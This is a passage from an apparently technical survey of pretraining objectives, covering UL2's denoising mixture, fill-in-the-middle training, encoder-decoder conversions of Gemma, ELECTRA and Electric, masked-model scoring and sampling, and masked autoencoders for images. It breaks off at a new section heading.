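T5's comparisons used fine-tuned models, which hid a weakness of span corruption. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) measured how well pretrained models predicted ordinary web text. An encoder-decoder trained only on span corruption had a log-perplexity of 7.23, equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 equally likely tokens. With prefix language modelling, the figure was 2.42, or about 11 tokens. Filling short gaps can teach a model facts and local wording, but it gives the model no practice in writing long passages.

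Tay and colleagues therefore trained one model on seven kinds of corruption in roughly equal shares. For a text of 512 tokens, they work out as follows:

- Two kinds hide 15% of the text, in about 26 spans of mean length 3 or about 10 spans of mean length 8.
- One hides the end of the text, on average the last 128 tokens, and the model continues from what comes before.
- Three hide half the text, in about 85, 32 or 4 spans.
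- One hides 15% in one or two spans with a mean length of 64.

When half the text is missing, the model has to write a lot from limited information, a task between filling small gaps and continuing a text. Each example also gives it more predictions to learn from.

In encoder-decoders with 335 million weights, the mixture beat span corruption on all nine measures, but the gains after fine-tuning were only 0.4% to 2.6%. The mixture helped much more when the model received one worked example in its input and no further training, raising the XSum score from 7.5 to 11.5. With 1 billion weights, UL2 scored slightly below T5 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning (83.3 against 84.7) but far above it with one example (45.4 against 29.4).

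Removing the continuation task from one version of the mixture lowered the one-shot XSum score from 11.5 to 7.3. Increasing the task's share to half the examples left that score about the same but lowered the one-shot SuperGLUE score from 41.3 to 38.1. Tay and colleagues recommended a share of about 20%. They did not report repeated runs, so the best share is less certain than the need to include the continuation task.

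UL2 also receives a token that identifies the type of corruption, and users can add the same token to a later task. The evidence that this helps is weaker. On XSum, a summarisation task, the short-gap token gave a one-shot score of 13.5, hardly more than the 13.2 without any token, and the token for extreme corruption lowered it to 8.9. It is also odd that the short-gap token worked best, since the long gaps were supposed to teach the model to write.

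UL2's mixture of denoising tasks does not require an encoder-decoder. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) used it to continue training PaLM, a large autoregressive model, without changing the architecture. *TESS 2* (2025) adapted it for a diffusion language model.

### Why large models predict the next token

By 2022, most of the largest language models were autoregressive, although denoising had done better in T5's tests. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, showed how these two facts could be consistent. They trained encoder-decoders with 11 billion weights and single networks with 4.8 billion on 168 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Then they tested zero-shot use, in which the model receives a written request but no examples or training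 for that task.

Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary next-token model did best, averaging 44.2% on one collection of tasks, compared with 39.9% for an encoder-decoder trained to continue text and 32.9% for guessing. On a second collection, all the models scored close to chance. Wang and colleagues left span corruption out of this comparison because models trained that way can't be prompted directly. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model pretrained only on span corruption was never given natural text without markers, and that every target it was trained to produce begins with one.

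The ranking reversed after multitask fine-tuning, in which the models were trained on many tasks phrased as written requests and then tested on new ones. The encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption now performed best on both collections. Next-token prediction was therefore the better objective for a model that would be prompted without further training, while denoising was better for one that would be fine-tuned.

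Next-token prediction also gets more training signal from the same computation. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the loss covered every token the model processed, compared with half for prefix language modelling and 18% for span corruption. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise of decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any inability of encoder-decoders.

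Developers can also train a model on one objective and then the other. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on next-token prediction, let it attend to its input in both directions, and trained it on span corruption for another 51 billion tokens. After multitask fine-tuning, it clearly beat the same model given 51 billion more tokens of next-token prediction. Similarly, in the encoder experiments, autoregressive training followed by masked training worked best.

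### Filling gaps with an autoregressive model

A programmer often wants to insert code in the middle of a file, where the lines after the gap matter as much as those before it. An autoregressive model can use both if the program rearranges the text. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut a document at two random places and moved the middle piece to the end. For example, "The train left an hour late, so we missed dinner" becomes

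The train left / we missed dinner / an hour late, so

with a marker at the start of each piece and an end marker after the last. The model then learns to predict each token from those before it, as usual. To fill a gap, a user supplies the text before and after it, and the model writes the middle until it produces the end marker.

In the new order, the model learns

p(beginning) × p(end | beginning) × p(middle | beginning, end).

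This product describes the same document as the ordinary left-to-right product, by the rules of probability. Unlike T5, the model is trained to predict the visible context as well as the missing piece, so rearranging the text does not reduce the number of predictions.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights on code and on ordinary text, with and without rearranging half the documents. The models were equally good at ordinary left-to-right prediction either way. In a further test, rearranging 90% of the documents did no harm, but rearranging all of them made ordinary prediction worse. The model filled 37.9% of randomly placed gaps in programs with working code when 50% of the documents were rearranged, and 42.0% when 90% were. The loss hardly changed, so it was a poor guide to how well the model filled gaps.

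Accuracy also depends on where the program cuts the training text. Models trained with cuts between arbitrary characters filled 32.1% of the random gaps correctly, compared with 10.2% for cuts between tokens and 1.5% for cuts between lines. Real gaps can begin in the middle of a token, and training with token or line cuts includes no examples of this.

Teaching a model to fill gaps after pretraining takes a lot of extra training. Bavarian and colleagues tried 16 ways of fine-tuning a model that had been trained on 100 billion tokens without rearrangement. Only the most intensive, which used 50 billion more tokens, matched a model trained to fill gaps from the start. They suggested that ordinary pretraining produces attention patterns that are slow to change.

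### Encoder-decoders since 2025

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* repeated the comparison of architectures with modern components, using models from 150 million to 8 billion weights and 1.6 trillion tokens. Its encoder-decoders learned by continuing text, so it tests the architecture and not denoising. Before fine-tuning, the decoder-only models predicted text better for most computing budgets and were much better at zero-shot tasks. After instruction tuning, a form of multitask fine-tuning, the encoder-decoders were as good or better and ran more efficiently.

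Developers can avoid the weaker pretraining by starting from a finished autoregressive model. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) copied the weights of Google's Gemma 2 into both an encoder and a decoder, then trained the pair on up to 2 trillion more tokens. They called the result T5Gemma. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the version with 2 billion weights in each half scored 46.1 on average, compared with 39.0 for the original 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. Pairing a 9-billion-weight encoder with the 2-billion-weight decoder raised the average to 50.6, and the model still generated text about as fast as the original 2-billion-weight model.

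These scores come from prefix language modelling. UL2's mixture gave better representations but usually weaker writing. In the smaller pair, the UL2 version scored 90.5 on SuperGLUE and 42.4 on the instruction benchmarks after instruction tuning alone, compared with 88.3 and 46.4 for the prefix version. However, the prefix version was also trained on a larger model's probabilities, while the UL2 version was not.

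In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the larger model's help. They tested encoder-decoders with 1 billion weights in each half. With the larger model's help, UL2 scored 40.2 and prefix training scored 38.8. UL2 without help scored 39.8. They chose UL2 without help and used it to convert Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders that also accept images. The table compares the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 with the largest of these encoder-decoders, which has about 4 billion weights in each half.

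| Type of task | Gemma 3, pretrained | T5Gemma 2, pretrained | Gemma 3, after further tuning | T5Gemma 2, after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (and facts, when pretrained) | 62.4 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Science, mathematics and code | 32.8 | 33.2 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Multilingual | 49.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| Images | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| Long texts | 50.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

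The benchmarks differ before and after tuning, so only neighbouring pairs of columns are comparable. T5Gemma 2 leads after tuning even though it received only light instruction tuning, while Gemma 3 also went through reinforcement learning. Google released only the pretrained T5Gemma 2 models, according to its *T5Gemma 2* announcement, whereas its *T5Gemma* release had included instruction-tuned ones.

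Some scores got worse, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the pretrained model's score fell from 65.7 to 53.1 after the conversion. On one test with texts of 128,000 tokens, the tuned T5Gemma 2 scored 39.5 and Gemma 3 scored 46.9. T5Gemma 2 has nearly twice as many weights as Gemma 3 and trained on about 2 trillion additional tokens. Without a Gemma 3 model that received the same extra training, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from denoising or from the separate encoder.

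## ELECTRA and the attempt to get an energy function for text

BERT learns to predict only a selected subset of tokens, usually 15% of the text. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trains the network to identify which tokens in a text have been replaced, which gives a training signal at every position. The same group then developed a version that assigns each token an energy. This raises the question of whether a mask-filling model's predictions together define a probability for a whole sentence.

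### Detecting replaced tokens

ELECTRA trains two networks together. The generator, a small masked language model, fills the hidden positions by sampling from its predictions. The discriminator takes the completed text and estimates the probability that each token is the original. Suppose "harbour" and "noon" are hidden in "The ferry left the harbour at noon", and the generator fills in "island" and "noon". The discriminator should mark "island" as replaced and every other token as original, including "noon", because the generator filled in the original word.

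The generator's loss, L_G, is the same as BERT's: the cross-entropy at the hidden positions. For the discriminator, let D_t be the estimated probability that the token at position t is the original, and let o_t be 1 if it is and 0 if not. The loss is

L_D = −Σ_t [ o_t log D_t + (1 − o_t) log(1 − D_t) ],

summed over all positions. Training minimises L_G + 50 L_D. The factor of 50 makes up for the smaller size of L_D, since the discriminator chooses between two answers and the generator among 30,000 tokens. After pretraining, engineers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator.

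ELECTRA resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator. But ELECTRA's generator learns only from the masked-prediction loss L_G, and gradients from the discriminator cannot flow back to it through the sampling of discrete tokens. Clark and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to reward the generator for fooling the discriminator. That generator restored 58% of the hidden tokens correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary one, and put most of its probability on a single token, so its replacements had little variety. The discriminator trained with it beat BERT but was worse than the standard ELECTRA.

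The discriminator learned best when the generator was a quarter to half its size. A formula for the ideal discriminator suggests one reason. If a token has true probability p in its context and the generator gives it probability g, the best output is

D = p(a + g) / (ap + g),

where a is the number of visible tokens per hidden one, 5.67 at a masking ratio of 15%. A token with p = 0.1 and g = 0.02 gets D = 0.97, while one with p = 0.02 and g = 0.1 gets 0.54. The output thus depends on how the data differ from the generator's predictions. With a perfect generator, g equals p and D always lies between 0.85 and 1, which leaves the discriminator little to learn. Clark and colleagues suggested another reason, that a strong generator forces the discriminator to use many of its weights to model the generator.

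### What the gain comes from

The table compares GLUE scores for BERT and ELECTRA models of the same size trained with the same amount of compute, including the compute used by ELECTRA's generator.

| Weights | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| 110 million | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 335 million | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The smallest ELECTRA trained in four days on one graphics processor and still outscored GPT (78.8), an early autoregressive model that used about 30 times as much computation. The largest matched RoBERTa's 88.9 with less than a quarter of the computation. Its lead over BERT in the table is probably inflated, because a shorter RoBERTa run scored 87.9 with slightly less computation than the BERT that Clark and colleagues trained.

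ELECTRA differs from BERT in three ways: its main network never receives mask tokens, it has a loss at every position, and it predicts whether each token was replaced instead of predicting the original token. Clark and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by training intermediate versions of the 110-million-parameter model.

| Hidden positions contain | Loss computed on | Task | GLUE |
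|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mask tokens (BERT) | Hidden 15% | Name the original token | 82.2 |
| Generator's tokens | Hidden 15% | Name the original token | 82.4 |
| Generator's tokens | Hidden 15% | Original or replaced? | 82.4 |
| Generator's tokens | All tokens | Name the original token | 84.3 |
| Generator's tokens (ELECTRA) | All tokens | Original or replaced? | 85.0 |

Extending the loss to all tokens added 1.9 points when the network predicted each token's identity and 2.6 when it gave a yes-or-no answer. Removing the mask tokens added only 0.2. This fits Wettig and colleagues' finding that extra predictions help as long as they do not reduce the available context. The yes-or-no task itself added at most 0.7 points. It may matter more for small networks, since small ELECTRA models stayed ahead of BERT even after both had stopped improving. Clark and colleagues speculated that a small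 network benefits from not having to model the full distribution over the vocabulary.

Two tasks account for two-thirds of the 110-million-weight ELECTRA's improvement over BERT in the average test score on eight GLUE tasks. ELECTRA beat BERT by 7.6 points on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and by 6.7 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another. Park and colleagues took an encoder pretrained with 50% masking and trained it to detect replaced tokens for another 100 billion tokens. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, but its average on the other GLUE tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. They concluded that the CoLA gain reflects the task's resemblance to replaced-token detection more than the general quality of the encoder. ELECTRA also beat BERT at finding answers in SQuAD passages (90.8 against 88.5), so its advantage isn't limited to judging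 grammatical acceptability.

DeBERTaV3 adopted replaced-token detection, but it performs poorly at retrieval, now a known weakness of encoders trained this way. ModernBERT, Ettin and UltraBERT kept masked prediction. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) returns to replaced-token detection for compact encoders and adds a text reconstruction task so that the same model can both classify texts and turn them into vectors for search.

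### Scoring a sentence one blank at a time

An autoregressive model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token. A masked model offers no such product, but it can still produce a score. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied the pseudo-log-likelihood,

PLL(x) = Σ_t log P(x_t | all the other tokens),

which takes one pass through the network for each token, with only that token hidden.

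For two words, the sum equals

log P(a, b) + log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

The second term measures how strongly the words go together, so the score counts their association twice. In the earlier example, "She flew to" continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles" equally often. Each word in a city's name is certain once the other is visible, so both endings have a PLL of 0. If these scores were treated as log probabilities, each ending would have a probability of 1, and the two would add up to 2.

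This bias can be useful when the task is to pick the most fluent sentence. GPT-2, an autoregressive model, gave "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.69, nearly all of it from the unlikely first word, while RoBERTa's PLL was −1.01. Salazar and colleagues used such scores to choose among 100 candidate transcripts of recorded speech, adding a multiple of the PLL to the speech recogniser's score. The share of wrong words fell from 7.26% to 5.64% with GPT-2 and to 5.41% with a BERT of similar size, although GPT-2 was trained on more than twice as much text. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the larger BERT scored the acceptable sentence higher in 84.8% of pairs and GPT-2 did so in 82.6%, while people chose it in 88.6%.

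The score can be too high for rare words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as unusual place names, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore also hide the later tokens of the same word. *CardioLM* (2026) uses both versions to assess models of cardiology texts in seven languages, and warns that such scores may wrongly favour general-purpose models over specialised ones. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) tries one and six mask tokens and keeps whichever gives the better result on each task.

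### Predictions that belong to no joint distribution

A more basic problem is that a network's predictions for different blanks may contradict each other. Let a and b be two words that can each be 0 or 1. Suppose the network predicts P(a=1|b=1) = 0.8 and P(a=1|b=0) = 0.2. The odds of a=1 are then 4 when b=1 and 0.25 when b=0, an odds ratio of 16. Suppose it also predicts P(b=1|a=1) = 0.6 and P(b=1|a=0) = 0.4. The odds of b=1 are then 1.5 when a=1 and 0.667 when a=0, an odds ratio of 2.25. Any joint distribution over a and b would give the same odds ratio in both directions, so none can match all four predictions.

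If both sets of predictions came from a joint distribution p(a, b), each ratio would equal

p(1,1) p(0,0) / ( p(1,0) p(0,1) ),

because the factors that turn joint probabilities into conditional ones cancel. But 16 is not 2.25, so no joint distribution has these four conditionals.

A joint distribution over two binary words has three free numbers, but a masked model outputs four. Young, Chen and You (2023) showed in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* that this surplus grows with longer texts and larger vocabularies. An autoregressive model specifies exactly as many numbers as the joint distribution requires, so its predictions cannot contradict each other in this way. A perfect masked model would also be consistent, because its predictions would match the conditional distributions of real text, so the contradictions come from imperfect training.

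To measure these inconsistencies, Young and colleagues put different pairs of neighbouring words, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs", in the same sentence. They calculated one of the eight conditional probabilities from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's own prediction. Over 7,431 such sets, the two values differed on average by a factor of about 2.3 for the smaller RoBERTa and 2.2 for the larger one. The researchers chose the word pairs automatically and warned that another selection could give different figures. UL2, which fills longer gaps, also gave different answers depending on which other parts of the text were hidden. Its answers under two masking patterns differed on about 14% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Taking the most confident answer from several patterns improved accuracy but didn't supply a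 joint distribution.

The same problem occurs with continuous data. *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) notes that conditional scores learned with random masks need not come from any joint density.

### Sampling from BERT

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, interpreted BERT as a Markov random field, which defines a joint distribution through a sum of scores:

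p(x) = exp( Σ_t f_t(x) ) / Z.

Here f_t(x) is BERT's raw output for token x_t when position t is hidden, before conversion into a probability, and Z is the normalising constant. They generated text by Gibbs sampling, starting with a row of mask tokens, then repeatedly picking a position, hiding it and drawing a new token from BERT's prediction. On a four-point fluency scale, people rated the smaller BERT's sentences 2.65 on average and GPT's 2.80. BERT's sentences were much more varied.

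The derivation contained an error. With two words, the exponent is f_1(a; b) + f_2(b; a), where the word after the semicolon is the visible context. The conditional distribution of a has to include both terms, because a is also the context for predicting b. Wang and Cho used only the first term. In a correction, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, Cho acknowledged that BERT's predictions are not the conditionals of this random field and may not belong to any joint distribution that is easy to derive.

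In the binary example, the two words agree 80% of the time after each update of a and 60% of the time after each update of b. If the program picks positions at random, the words agree 70% of the time in the long run. Gibbs sampling therefore produces text from a definite distribution, but this distribution depends on the order of the updates, and its conditionals differ from those the network learned.

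Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, began by choosing an energy E(x) for the whole sentence. They tried minus the PLL and minus the sum of the raw scores. BERT then only proposes changes, and the program accepts a change from x to x′ with probability

min( 1, e^(−E(x′)) q(x|x′) / ( e^(−E(x)) q(x′|x) ) ),

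where q(x′|x) is the probability that BERT proposes x′ when the current sentence is x. The unknown constant Z cancels. In the binary example with the PLL energy, e^(−E) is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when both words are 1, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 when a is 1 and b is 0. From the first state, BERT proposes b=0 with probability 0.4 and would propose the reverse change with probability 0.6. The program accepts with probability (0.08 × 0.6)/(0.48 × 0.4), or 25%.

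Correcting the sampling with this rule improved the samples. In German-to-English translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 9.0 with Gibbs sampling to 24.7 with the new sampler and the PLL energy. A version that gradually concentrated on low-energy sentences reached 30.1, close to an autoregressive model's 30.2. In open-ended writing, readers rated the coherence of the smaller BERT's sentences at 2.05 out of 4 with the raw-score energy, compared with 1.23 for Gibbs sampling.

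The method is slow because calculating the energy of each proposal takes one pass per token. For a 30-token sentence and 100 sweeps, it needs about 90,000 passes, while an autoregressive model needs 30. In open-ended writing, only about a tenth of the steps changed the sentence.

Correct sampling also doesn't make the energy correct. In the binary example, the PLL energy makes the words agree 86% of the time, more than either set of predictions implies, because it multiplies their odds ratios (16 × 2.25 = 36). Even if the network's conditionals were consistent, this energy would square their odds ratio. Goyal and colleagues took the quality of their samples as evidence that masked training implicitly learns an energy for whole sentences. The results show that low energy is associated with good sentences, but not that the energy gives them the right probabilities.

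### Finding the nearest joint distribution

For two hidden words, a program can calculate the joint distribution exactly and test it. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, compared four ways of constructing this distribution from BERT. The table gives the perplexity per word (lower is better) for the smaller BERT on sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing inference, and on XSum news summaries.

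| Construction | SNLI, random pairs | SNLI, adjacent words | XSum, adjacent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both words and predict them independently | 19.0 | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| PLL energy, normalised | 21.7 | 126.1 | 47.6 |
| Chain of ratios | 22.6 | 589.0 | 174.3 |
| Nearest joint distribution | 12.7 | 21.6 | 8.4 |

For this model, the PLL energy did worse than assuming that the words are independent, though for the larger BERT it was sometimes better. Using raw scores instead raised the perplexity for adjacent SNLI words to 13,568, although Goyal and colleagues had found raw scores better for open-ended writing. So an energy can help a sampler find readable sentences and still give very poor probabilities.

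The chain of ratios starts from a reference pair, such as (0, 0), and uses

p(a, b) / p(0, 0) = [ P(a|b) / P(a=0|b) ] × [ P(b|a=0) / P(b=0|a=0) ].

If the conditionals are consistent, this recovers the true joint distribution from any reference pair. The conditionals in the binary example are inconsistent, so the result depends on which pair is used as the reference. p(1,1) is 58% if the reference is (0, 0) and 22% if it is (1, 1).

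The best construction searches for the joint distribution whose conditionals have the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from BERT's. In the binary example, it makes the words agree 70% of the time, a compromise between 80% and 60%. On random pairs from SNLI, its conditionals predicted single words better than BERT's own, with a perplexity of 10.8 against 11.2. This suggests that enforcing consistency during training might help, though on XSum its conditionals were slightly worse than BERT's. Each pair took more than 28,000 passes through BERT, and the calculation is infeasible for whole sentences.

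### Electric: an energy for each token

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, addressed the cost of scoring. Their model, Electric, reads the undamaged sentence and outputs an energy E_t(x) for every token. The energy defines the probability of that token given the others:

P(x_t | the others) = exp(−E_t(x)) / Z_t.

Computing Z_t would require running the network once for every token in the vocabulary, so Clark and colleagues trained Electric by noise-contrastive estimation. A small second network proposes replacements for 15% of the tokens, and Electric has to tell them from the originals. For n original and k replaced tokens, the probability that a token is original is

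n exp(−E_t) / ( n exp(−E_t) + k q ),

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the token. The loss is the cross-entropy of this classification. It is lowest when exp(−E_t) equals the true conditional probability, and then Z_t is 1 without anyone having calculated it. To save computation, the program replaces all k tokens in one copy of the text, so Electric learns from contexts that contain some errors.

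ELECTRA solves almost the same classification problem but is not given q, so its output mixes the data's probabilities with the generator's. Putting q into the formula leaves only the data's probabilities for the network to learn. This requires a q for every token, masked or not, so Clark and colleagues replaced the masked generator with a less accurate pair of networks that read the text from opposite ends.

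Electric scored 84.1 on GLUE, between BERT (82.2) and ELECTRA (85.1). Its weaker second network accounted for about half of the gap to ELECTRA. When used to score speech transcripts, Electric had a word error rate of 5.65%, slightly higher than BERT's 5.41%, but it needed one pass per sentence, while BERT needed one per token. Trained on a public recreation of GPT-2's data, Electric had an error rate of 5.18%, better than GPT-2's 5.64%.

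Electric still does not assign an energy to the whole sentence. The sum of its token energies is minus the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), with the same double counting, and its conditionals can contradict each other just as BERT's can. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) therefore classes it as a conditional energy model. A single energy E(x) would make all the conditionals consistent, because each would follow from comparing E for sentences that differ in one token. But predicting one token would require computing E with every vocabulary token in that position.

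Recent work takes up these questions for masked diffusion models, which train at all masking ratios and so obtain a bound on the likelihood. *DELA* (2026) trains on one hidden token at a time and justifies this with a proof that the single-token conditionals determine the joint distribution if they are consistent and every sentence has a probability above zero. The conditionals of trained networks are not consistent, and the second condition matters too. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are the only possible endings, each word is certain given the other, whether New York makes up 50% of the cases or 90%, so the conditionals do not determine how often each ending occurs.

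*Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a sampler that approximates drawing tokens jointly when it fills several blanks at once. *DiffScore* (2026) scores a text by hiding random parts of it many times and averaging the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. By default, it omits the weights that would make this average a bound on the likelihood, because they are numerically unstable when few tokens are hidden. The result is therefore again a score for comparing texts, not a probability.

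## Masked autoencoders: predicting the hidden pixels of an image

Researchers had trained networks to fill in missing parts of images before BERT, but image encoders began to benefit from masked prediction about three years after it. The difficulty was finding a task that a network could not solve by copying nearby pixels.

### Early attempts

Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues pointed out in *Context Encoders* (2016) that earlier denoising networks had to repair only small, local damage, which requires little knowledge of what an image shows. They removed larger regions, up to a quarter of the image, and trained a network to fill them in. With squared error, the network produced blurry averages of everything that could fit the gap. Adding an adversarial loss, in which a second network is trained to distinguish filled-in images from real ones, made the results sharper. The researchers could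 not get this loss to work with the network they used for learning features, so they trained that network with squared error alone.

Their pretraining helped only a little. After fine-tuning to recognise objects in photographs, the network scored 56.5%, compared with 53.3% for one that started from random weights and 78.2% for one pretrained on labelled images. The shape of the missing region also mattered. When it was always a square in the centre, the network learned features tied to the square's edges, which were less useful for undamaged images.

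In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) treated images like text. They shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels, replaced every colour with the nearest of 512 standard colours, and fed the 1,024 pixels as a sequence to iGPT, a transformer with 1.4 billion weights. One version predicted the next pixel, and another predicted a hidden 15% of the pixels, the same share as in BERT. In a linear probe on ImageNet, the masked version was 6 percentage points behind the next-pixel version, which reached 60.3%. After fine-tuning, the two were about equal, at 66.5% and 66.3%. The next-pixel model's best features came from its middle layers. Chen and colleagues suggested that the earlier layers build a general representation of the image and the later ones turn it into pixel predictions.

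Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, doubted that pixels were a good target because they thought predicting them makes a model use its capacity on fine detail and short-range patterns. They used a separately trained network to convert each image into a 14 by 14 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192, one code per patch. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, in rectangular blocks, and predicts their codes with a cross-entropy loss, much as BERT predicts words.

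After a short pretraining run and fine-tuning on ImageNet, BEiT classified 82.9% of images correctly. With pixels as the target instead of codes, accuracy was 81.0%, below the 81.8% of a similar network without any pretraining. Bao and colleagues concluded that the codes were key to BEiT's performance. But their experiments suggest that the masks also contributed to the poor result with pixels. Hiding scattered patches instead of blocks lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 82.8% with codes, and from 81.0% to 80.5% with pixels. Scattered patches are easier to guess from their surroundings, which reduced accuracy more when the target was pixels.

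### Why images need a higher masking ratio

The first masked model to succeed with pixels as the target hid 75% of the patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued that images contain far more redundancy than text. People choose words to convey information, so restoring a missing word often requires understanding the sentence. In an image, a patch of sky or grass usually continues into the next patch, so a network can often fill a small gap by extending the colours and lines around it.

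A patch away from the image border has eight neighbours. If the program hides each patch independently with probability r, it hides all eight neighbours with probability r⁸, which is about 3 in 10 million at a ratio of 15%, 7 in 10,000 at 40%, and 1 in 10 at 75%. At low ratios, nearly every hidden patch touches a visible one. At 75%, the network must often rely on evidence from farther away. The usual ratios are 15% for text and 75% for images, but the gap is smaller for later text encoders, which did well on some tasks with ratios of 30% to 50%.

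### The procedure and its cost

A masked autoencoder (MAE) processes an image of 224 by 224 pixels as follows:

1. The program cuts the image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values, or 768 numbers. A linear map turns these numbers into a vector, and the program adds another vector that encodes the patch's position.
2. It shuffles the 196 vectors, keeps the first 49 and removes the other 147.
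3. The encoder, a transformer, processes only the 49 visible patches.
4. The program adds 147 copies of a single learned vector, the mask token, and puts all 196 vectors back in their original order. It then adds position vectors again, because the mask tokens would otherwise be indistinguishable.
5. The decoder, a smaller transformer, processes all 196 vectors and outputs 768 pixel values for each patch.

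The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches,

L = (1/147) Σ_{i in M} ‖x_i − z_i‖² / 768,

where M is the set of hidden patches, x_i contains the true pixel values of patch i, and z_i contains the decoder's output.

Removing the hidden patches, instead of replacing them with mask tokens as BERT does, saves a lot of computation. In an attention layer, 196 patches form 196² = 38,416 pairs, while 49 patches form 2,401, one sixteenth as many. The rest of the encoder's computation is proportional to the number of patches, so it falls to a quarter. The decoder handles all 196 patches but needs only 9% as much computation per patch as the encoder.

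Ignoring the extra saving in attention, the encoder and decoder together use 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 times the compute needed to run the encoder on every patch. If the encoder also processed the mask tokens, the total would be 1.09, or 3.2 times as much. Kaiming He and colleagues report a factor of 3.3. For an encoder with 304 million weights, leaving out the mask tokens cut training time on the same hardware from 42 hours to 15.

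### Masks, decoders and targets

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that this 304-million-weight model classified correctly as He and colleagues varied its design. The standard version hides 75% of the patches at random and has an eight-layer decoder. Without pretraining, the same network reached 82.5%.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 73.5 |
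| Encoder also processes mask tokens | 84.2 | 59.6 |
| Decoder with 1 layer | 84.8 | 65.5 |
| Decoder with 12 layers | 84.4 | 73.3 |
| Target: normalised pixels | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| Target: main principal components of each patch | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| Target: the codes used in BEiT | 85.3 | 71.6 |
| 50% hidden, in large blocks | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| 75% hidden, in large blocks | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| 75% hidden, in a regular grid | 84.0 | 66.0 |

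Including mask tokens in the encoder's input lowered linear-probe accuracy by 14 points. Mask tokens then make up three quarters of the input during pretraining and none of it afterwards, a more extreme form of the mismatch that BERT's 80/10/10 rule was meant to reduce. The standard encoder receives no mask tokens, but its input also changes, from 49 patches per image during pretraining to 196 afterwards.

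Linear-probe accuracy rose steadily with the masking ratio, from 54.6% at the low end to 73.5% at a ratio of 75%. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the ratio and worked well anywhere between 40% and 80%.

The shape of the mask determines how far hidden patches are from visible ones. Masking large blocks made the task harder than masking the same share of patches at random, and gave blurrier reconstructions and worse representations. The regular grid keeps one patch in every four, so each hidden patch touches a visible one at a side or a corner. It gave sharper reconstructions than random masks but worse representations, so the quality of the restored image is a poor guide to the quality of the encoder.

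Normalising the pixels means subtracting each patch's mean from its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the patch's overall brightness, which is often easy to guess from its surroundings, and gives more weight to local contrast. Keeping only the main principal components has the opposite effect of discarding fine detail, and it lowered accuracy. This result is evidence against Bao and colleagues' argument that fine detail is a distraction.

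Codes had no advantage over normalised pixels in the table or in further tests on detecting and outlining objects. Pixels also make the method simpler, because the network that produces the codes needs its own training, here on 250 million images. Pixel targets failed earlier in BEiT because of the rest of its design. When He and colleagues ran BEiT's own code with the larger network, they still found pixels worse than codes, at 83.5% against 85.2%.

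Random masking also largely replaces data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety. MAE still reached 84.0% without random cropping or flipping, and random colour changes made its results worse. Contrastive methods such as MoCo v3 depend on such alterations. Two such methods lost 13 and 28 points in earlier experiments that allowed only cropping.

### The gap between linear probes and fine-tuning

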